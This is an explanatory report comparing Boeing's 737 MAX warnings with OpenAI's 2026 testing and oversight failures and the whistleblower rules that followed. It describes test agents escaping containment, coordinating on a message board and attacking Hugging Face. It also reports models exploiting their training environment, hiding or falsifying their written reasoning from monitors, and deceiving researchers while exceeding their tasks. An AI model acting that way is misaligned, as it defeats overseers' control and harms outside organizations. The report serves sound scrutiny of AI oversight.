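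METR also warned that testing a model before release can't show whether it has learned to hide misbehavior from its developer's monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said this had not changed its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information.

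Outside testers can also run out of time to check safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not verify before launch that the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked. It adds that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute.

Governments and OpenAI have since become more willing to slow releases. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer, because of security concerns. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase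 of embedded assessments* that it had begun letting METR, Apollo Research and two other groups assess its models and monitoring from inside the company. This could give testers the access that METR wanted, though it is too early to know whether their findings will delay anything. By then, OpenAI's own staff had also raised new warnings about testing.

### Taking a model back

OpenAI took days to withdraw the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, whereas the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. A company that can quickly undo a mistake has good reason to accept more doubt before a launch. Users also found the fault within two days, after OpenAI's scored tests had missed it.

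The quick rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI returned to a late-March version, which staff called GG, because it had gains in math, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and hundreds of millions of people went back to a chatbot that still flattered them, though less obviously.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who had begun talking to the chatbot about suicide in March, before the April update. The cases don't prove that ChatGPT caused each crisis, and many of them can't be blamed on an update that lasted only a few days. But OpenAI could miss cases like these because a person in a private crisis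 might not complain at all, unlike the users who publicly mocked the cereal cafe answer, and because OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress at the time.

Withdrawing a model would also do little about the dangers that the preparedness team had one week to test for in May 2024. If a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, that person still has them after an earlier version is restored the next day. Being able to reverse a launch is a fair reason to try out a new tone quickly, but a poor reason to rush the catastrophic-risk tests.

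## Warnings about model testing at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI can withdraw a released model, but a model can also do harm during testing. In 2026 two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not watching its newest models closely enough during tests. The executives replied that testing had to keep moving to release the models on time. Some months later, models under test attacked other organizations. Among warnings at AI companies, this is the closest parallel to Boeing's internal emails, because reporters have seen the messages and an accident followed.

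### The emails and the answer

The New York Times revealed the exchange on September 29, 2026, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reproduces the opening paragraphs of the Times article. The two employees wrote that they worried OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge their abilities or to keep them secure. Executives told them the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

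The Times saw the emails but paraphrased them. It did not name the executives or the employees, who were not authorized to speak publicly. It dated the emails only to "months before" OpenAI's models went rogue in July, which probably means spring 2026 or earlier. The exact wording may still become public. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the July attack, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

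The headline's word "ignored" is slightly unfair to the executives, who did reply, though they answered a safety question with a fact about the schedule. The Boeing engineers who asked about MCAS got technical answers that turned out to be wrong, while the OpenAI employees, according to the Times, got no technical answer.

According to a Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), the two employees said staff had raised concerns about the safety of model testing for months. Staff had also asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage its everyday security had flaws. The two said the company ignored these concerns or acted too slowly each time. Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Altman was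 not deeply involved. That doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey received the two emails.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said it had slowed some of its AI development and recognized that it needed to improve its safety practices faster. He did not dispute the emails in the remarks 凤凰网 reported. His point about internal channels also misses the complaint, because the two employees, like Ed Pierson at Boeing, had no trouble reaching people with the power to act.

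Other employees had been taking security concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some believed that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. The article followed OpenAI's disclosure that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. These employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily get hold of OpenAI's secrets, which is a different danger from a model breaking out of a test. Their accounts therefore support the claim that OpenAI neglected security but add little to the case about model testing.

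Outside researchers had similar experiences. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey complained in a shared Slack channel about how far the researchers had gone to prove their point. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. The report sat in OpenAI's official program for such findings until Patrick Wardle, one of the foundation's analysts, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who responded promptly.

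### The July 2026 attack

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their closed test environment and reached the internet. They then attacked outside organizations, mainly Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

OpenAI was slow to recognize that its own models had hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on July 20 and said so publicly a day later.

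OpenAI asked the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine what the models had done. They found that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, pointed out how early OpenAI could have noticed what was happening.

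### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, a month before the Times revealed the emails. In it, OpenAI listed several occasions on which its staff or monitoring tools had picked up something unusual:

| Date (2026) | What staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The activity continued |
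| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, closed the known gaps and restarted hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, and began containing the agents on July 20 |

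Agents reached the internet again on July 8, the day after the tests restarted, through a previously unknown flaw. They did most of the damage to Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The June 27 decision is the hardest to defend, but it is understandable. An agent is supposed to hack in a hacking test, so responders who traced the alert to the test had a ready explanation for it. Similarly, engineers at Boeing's June 2016 meeting felt reassured because they expected the stick shaker to go off at the same time as MCAS.

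An internal team had seen the message board in May, and on-call responders found it again in June. Yet according to OpenAI, on July 5 and 6 the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Michael Teal similarly had not heard of the ten-second result when he approved the stronger MCAS.

### Did the warnings describe the fault?

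The two employees gave a general warning that OpenAI wasn't monitoring models properly during tests. Models then misbehaved during tests for days before anyone at the company stopped them. The Times' account doesn't suggest that the employees predicted an escape or identified the service through which the agents got out, but their warning was much more closely related to the accident than Pierson's warning about the factory was to the MAX crashes.

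OpenAI has since confirmed much of what they said. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring on models its own staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every training run and test in which a model could use tools. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its released products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. It had switched off some safeguards for the tests to measure the models' full abilities. That is a sound reason to let a model attempt things it would normally refuse, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching more closely.

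Heeding the emails might not have kept the agents from getting out on July 8, because better monitoring would not have closed the unknown flaw. But the agents spent about three days online before they did serious damage to Hugging Face. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. With that system in place and someone willing to stop the tests, the attack would probably have ended before it got far.

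An alert went off on June 27, but the tests continued. If OpenAI had answered the emails only by buying more monitoring, without "someone willing to stop the tests", its on-call staff might just have had more alerts to explain away.

Training was also part of the cause, and monitoring affects training only indirectly. Axios reported that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools failed, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. The unreleased research model that did most of the hacking had trained while the message board and the unauthorized internet access were available. If OpenAI had shut both down in late May, when a team first noticed them, it might have had a better-behaved model and a more secure test environment in July.

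The evidence on schedule pressure is mixed. The executives' reply is more explicit about it than anything in the MCAS emails about sensors. But OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so a launch date can't directly explain why that model was running. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. The reply shows how executives weighed speed against monitoring in general, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27.

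Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from their tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training for the severity of its cases, but thought the other companies were not much better. If several companies with different managers had the same kind of accident in the same year, the executives' reply is unlikely to be the whole explanation. All of the companies may have underestimated how good their models had become at hacking.

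### The August pause

OpenAI slowed down after the attack. It first stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then resumed the work in stages under tighter controls.

A second worry arose in August. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model crosses if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards while developing such a model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

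In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold, though it did not formally rate the model as Critical. It said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that lacked the new security controls. It added that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios, however, a different model from the same family had gained administrator rights inside OpenAI's systems on July 19.

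Some experts thought OpenAI had been late to reach this point. Fortune reported on July 25 that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed one of the company's red lines. One expert said the phrase "all severity levels" was open to dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were severe enough to count. A company that writes its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it can use unclear wording to argue that the model hasn't. In August OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

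On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones and gathered evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI cited both the July attack and the results on Astra as reasons, so the pause can't be credited to the safety framework alone. It also postponed the large run before starting it, which is easier than stopping one halfway. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) judged that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability.

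The most useful change was a new rule for alerts. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, which gives some idea of what the two employees had been asking for, and perhaps of why executives in a hurry were unreceptive.

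The reforms did not convince Senator Blumenthal, who had also investigated Boeing. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI, he accused the company of taking steps that would make such incidents harder to detect and investigate (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He called for mandatory independent audits.

The pause was also short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months after it learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Later that month it disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorized connections nobody had noticed. It again paused training of its most advanced models and began a wider review, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI was now finding and disclosing such failures faster than in June, but two months of work had not stopped them.

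### A model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the reasons reported by the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. According to the Times, the company acted on its researchers' safety concerns.

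OpenAI gave up the launch after its own testers objected, even though it had a date and expected the product to be a major improvement. This is the best evidence against the view that OpenAI overrides its staff whenever a launch is near. In April 2025, by contrast, it had released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. None of the warnings about MCAS before the crashes led Boeing to hold back the 737 MAX.

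The cancellation came after two months of bad publicity and one day before the Times published its article. The testers also had clear evidence that a model had lied and exceeded its limits, while the two employees who wrote the emails could point only to a gap in procedure. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI would have listened to the same researchers in the spring.

OpenAI had made a smaller decision of this kind earlier in the year. In July it described pausing its own staff's access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, because the model had behaved in ways that the usual tests had missed, and restoring access after adding safeguards. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so it must be able to pause or withdraw a model. That is true, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, when a company can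 do a lot of damage without releasing anything.

### Alarm among staff in November

By the autumn, some employees wanted more than better monitoring. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24), Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models or to keep the best ones for internal use.

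Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. The sources said the most advanced models had begun to hide some of that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. The first stage of OpenAI's new system inspects activity inside the model, so the system does not depend on written reasoning alone. But if the sources are right, the kind of monitoring that would have caught the July attack may become less reliable as models improve.

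Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that they would put profits first. This is evidence of what some staff think, but it is weaker than the emails because the sources are anonymous, some of them work outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of the research staff. Mills doesn't describe a case in which an executive insisted on releasing a model over an objection, so nobody can check whether this has ever happened.

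In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve its security. The delay was an actual decision, though Anthropic did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted. The other statements were about intentions, much like Boeing's promises to put safety before schedule.

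Leaders of both companies have said similar things in public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. So the managers of the staff in Mills's account largely agree that the danger is real, whereas the managers of Boeing's engineers thought the airplane was fine. The argument at the AI companies is about whether to stop.

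Both companies have stronger models that they have not released, but that alone doesn't show that staff objections are holding those models back, because an AI company always has newer models in testing than on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only clear case in which concerns like these stopped a planned launch.

Keeping a model inside the company may also be less cautious than it sounds. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack supports this, since OpenAI had never planned to release the model that led it.

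## Rules for raising concerns inside AI companies

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about model testing got a reply, but no rule required anyone to address their concerns. An employee with similar doubts can now turn to a company policy on raising concerns, California's SB 53 and, in some cases, European whistleblower law, and will soon be able to turn to an outside auditor. Most of these arrangements date from 2026. They give employees a fair amount of protection from punishment but do very little to make a company reconsider a launch date.

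### Exit agreements and the 2024 letter

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous terms. In July, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission about a wider set of contracts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing The Washington Post, reports their allegation that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized workers who took concerns to federal regulators. The agreements also allegedly made workers give up their right to whistleblower awards, which the government pays for useful tips. A company rarely has to enforce such a contract, because employees who fear it keep quiet.

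On June 4, between the Vox report and the complaint to the regulator, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". AI News' *AI pioneers turn whistleblowers demand safeguards* lists its four requests to AI companies:

- Do not enforce non-disparagement clauses or retaliate against employees who raise concerns about risk.
- Give employees a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts.
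- Let employees discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by members of its board, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. It had opened the hotline that April, according to the web page for its *Raising Concerns Policy*. The hotline met only part of the second request because it led to OpenAI's own staff, not to regulators or independent experts.

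The autumn version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) asked staff to speak up if they suspected or observed misconduct, but launching a model after a rushed week of tests is not misconduct in the ordinary sense.

### Company policies in 2026

OpenAI rewrote its policy on raising concerns in January 2026. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, had reviewed the 2024 version with outside experts and sent OpenAI its criticisms. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, though it had little competition. AIWI points out that Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules it has not made public.

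| | OpenAI: an AI safety concern | Anthropic: a breach of its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| Anonymity | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through NAVEX, an outside reporting service |
| Who looks into it | Compliance staff, with experts on the subject | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
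| Time limits | None in the policy; California law requires monthly updates | None known, apart from California's monthly updates |
| Access to the board | Compliance may pass a concern to the Safety and Security Committee | The 2024 framework promised a route to directors for reports about the officer |
| Power to delay a launch | None for the employee or for Compliance | None known; the company can pause if it chooses |
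| Published figures on use | None known | None known |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published anything equivalent. AIWI once called OpenAI the only exception to the industry's secrecy, and Anthropic has since become another. Google and Meta do publish general codes of conduct that explain how to report wrongdoing, but employees' doubts about a model's tests often involve no wrongdoing. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies. It campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so it has a reason to stress this, but Boeing employees told an expert panel much the same about Speak Up.

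OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sorts reports into two kinds, misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules, or endangering people at work. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks the proposed investigators for conflicts of interest, and normally sends an update within 30 days. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming or in launch processes, and some of its staff complained about such gaps when it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI sets no deadline for responding to safety concerns.

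At OpenAI, compliance staff review a safety concern with experts to check whether "the right decision makers" have made, or are making, the decision with enough information. If they think so, they can take no further action. Otherwise they may take the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. OpenAI says the process is "not considered a formal investigation".

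There is a decent reason to treat the two kinds of report differently. An investigator can find out whether someone took a bribe, but two competent researchers can disagree about whether a week of tests is enough, and a compliance officer is unlikely to know better than either. The weakness of this review is that it mostly checks who made the decision and what information they had. Boeing's June 2016 MCAS meeting might well have passed this review, because the relevant engineers attended and discussed false sensor readings.

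OpenAI bans retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating a colleague, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Any employer would need that exception, but it is also what a manager could most easily use to disguise retaliation. Employees may go to a government agency without telling OpenAI first. However, OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, so the letter's request for public discussion of risks remains mostly unmet.

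Reports to Anthropic's narrower channel are easier to judge because they concern a broken promise rather than a bad feeling, but the channel's strength depends on what the company has promised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. An employee who thinks Anthropic should follow those recommendations whatever its rivals do probably has no breach to report. Since February 2026, Anthropic's employees have also been able to make informal inquiries about a possible breach, which should help someone who isn't sure.

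Anthropic has also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its framework does not require a pause. The clarification does not oblige anyone to consider a pause because an employee has asked for one.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). Some duties, including providing an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly qualify. Google, Meta and xAI must therefore have such a channel, even though outsiders can't read its rules.

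The channel has to accept reports from a covered employee who believes in good faith that a catastrophic risk created by the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, in the words of the California Legislature. It also has to accept reports from a covered employee who believes that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve something such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would have fallen far short of this definition.

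California's SB 53 defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope of this definition ambiguous. It surely includes a member of a preparedness team, but it may not include an engineer who runs the servers and notices agents reaching the internet. Other employees are protected when they report a violation of the Act, but not when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. The law applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

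After a report, the company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. The state's Labor Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets out these duties. They are a real improvement on what Boeing offered for years, when people who used Speak Up often heard nothing. However, directors who receive a report don't have to act on it, and the company can meet the monthly requirement by truthfully reporting that the investigation continues.

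The Act is firmer about retaliation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* is critical of the law overall but notes that it bars developers from stopping covered employees from reporting such dangers to the authorities. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees. Employers must also tell staff about these rights, for instance through an annual written notice that employees acknowledge, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

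The provision of California's SB 53 that comes closest to affecting a launch requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that releases a model in breach of its framework breaks state law. An employee can report this to the state attorney general, who can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can write it loosely. No state agency approves models before release, so any penalty would come afterwards.

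The Act should also produce the first official figures on reports of this kind. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports received from covered employees. The summary will not include reports made only within the companies.

### European and federal law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires private employers with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and tell the person who made it the outcome within three months of the acknowledgement. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people who report breaches of law, so it does not cover someone who objects to a lawful launch because they consider it unwise.

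OpenAI's policy has an appendix for Europe that extends its protections to former employees, job applicants, suppliers and others. It designates Compliance as the impartial function the EU directive requires, and reporters can ask to meet Compliance in person. The appendix also explains that European law may protect employees who go public, for example if they reported the matter and saw no appropriate action within the legal time limits, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. These protections are close to the last request in the 2024 letter, and US law gives AI employees no general equivalent.

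The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model. The Commission does not approve models before release, so a report to the AI Office is much more likely to affect a model already in use than one about to be released.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would let AI workers who suffer retaliation for reporting security vulnerabilities or violations complain to the Labor Department and then go to court. It would not require companies to set up a reporting channel or respond to concerns raised through it. The bill does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse if it still has not passed when the current Congress ends in early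 January 2027.

### The White House accord

The federal government has asked AI companies for promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

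The companies agreed to four layers of control, which *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes at length. The accord gave no dates, but the signatories settled them at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

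| Layer | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and use | A roadmap by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

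Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for it. In September the companies promised to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, but in the December statement, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to "hire" one. Listed companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, so this arrangement is not damning in itself. But those firms work to legal standards under a regulator that can punish them, and a listed US company can't properly file its annual report without their opinion.

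The accord has nothing comparable. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes it for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then pass them, or agree to examine so little that a good report is meaningless. Desai is right about this gap, though she runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

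The auditor also has no say over releases. Under the accord, it assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and reports its findings to the board's committee, which should see that any issues are fixed. The committee could tell management to delay a launch, but the accord doesn't require issues to be fixed first, and Desai assumes that the developer itself will decide whether a finding justifies restricting a release.

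Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the text. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was getting access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. It also set a standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits that standard well. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a harder case because it has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight at all.

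OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research matters more to a worried employee because its terms cover what staff tell the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes those terms, under which Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

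Such a rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published in an official-looking report. It also means that a researcher who confides in an assessor cannot be sure the public will ever learn the substance of what they said. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but thought the deal fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

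### A concern three days before a launch

Suppose an OpenAI tester in San Francisco learns on a Monday that the company used an earlier checkpoint of its next model to test whether it would help with biological weapons. The version due out on Thursday has been trained further since then. The tester knows that nobody has checked the new version, but doesn't know whether it is dangerous.

OpenAI advises starting with ordinary discussion among colleagues, and this is the tester's best chance. If the people running the launch agree, they can repeat the tests or ask for a delay, much as researchers' objections led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But they may reply that the tested version is nearly identical to the one being launched, as OpenAI did when former staff raised the same complaint in 2025.

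That afternoon the tester files an anonymous report through the Integrity Line, although its details could identify them because few people would know which checkpoint the team had used. Compliance has no deadline for its review. It needs experts to explain the problem, and with three days left before the launch, the best-informed experts are probably the people preparing it. They might tell Compliance on Wednesday that the right people had already considered the matter, and the review could end there. If Compliance instead takes the report to the Safety Advisory Group, the group can recommend a delay, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. The report itself doesn't stop the launch, so if no one has reached a decision by Thursday, the model is released.

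The tester could try reporting the problem as misconduct. OpenAI classifies intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct and lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. The same facts could therefore fall under either procedure, depending on whether anyone broke the rules on purpose. The tester should get an acknowledgement of a misconduct report by Wednesday, but the promised update could come almost four weeks after the launch.

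SB 53 gives the tester better legal protection but no more time before the release. Someone who tests models for biological risks is very probably a covered employee. But a missing test is not obviously a "specific and substantial danger", and it violates the Act only if OpenAI promised in its framework to test the final version or something close to it. The first monthly update on the tester's report would arrive about 27 days after the launch, and the directors might not see the report for three months. The attorney general could open an inquiry on Tuesday but has no power under the Act to delay Thursday's release.

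A colleague in Dublin with the same concern might wait until the following Monday for an acknowledgement. If OpenAI has hired an outside auditor by then, the auditor could take up the concern and tell the board's committee, which might not meet for weeks.

A company could close most of this gap by itself by promising that when someone files a safety concern about a model before launch, a named person who isn't responsible for the launch date will answer the substance in writing before the model goes out. Because companies update their models often, the promise would have to be limited to concerns about serious harm, and require an answer rather than agreement, so that one stubborn employee couldn't hold up every release. Answering the imagined tester might take a day of repeated tests. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is already more demanding than that.

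## What the Boeing and AI cases share and where they differ

A written answer before launch would have helped with some of the warnings at Boeing and OpenAI but not others, because the warnings failed in different ways. The table lists five recurring problems. A problem is "documented" if records or the companies' own accounts establish it, and "alleged or uncertain" if it rests on one side's word or incomplete evidence.

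| Problem | Documented | Alleged or uncertain | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fixed a date or target before it had the evidence | Boeing's no-simulator promise; GPT-4o's 2024 launch; the reply to OpenAI's 2026 emails | Wisk's 2025 flight deadline | The MCAS sensor emails; GPT-4o's 2025 update |
| People who shared the target dismissed the doubt | The June 2016 MCAS review; Boeing's reply to Pierson; the 2025 update; the 2026 emails | OpenAI's June 27 alert | The rejected rivet repair at Renton; GPT-6.1 Astra |
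| The people who decided never heard the doubt | The FAA, on the AOA Disagree alert | Boeing's program leaders, on the ten-second result; OpenAI's incident leaders, on the message board | Pierson's warning; the 2025 update; the 2026 emails |
| The company paid the people who judged its product | Boeing's authorized representatives; AI companies' own testers; auditors under the White House accord | None | FAA engineers; the UK AI Security Institute |
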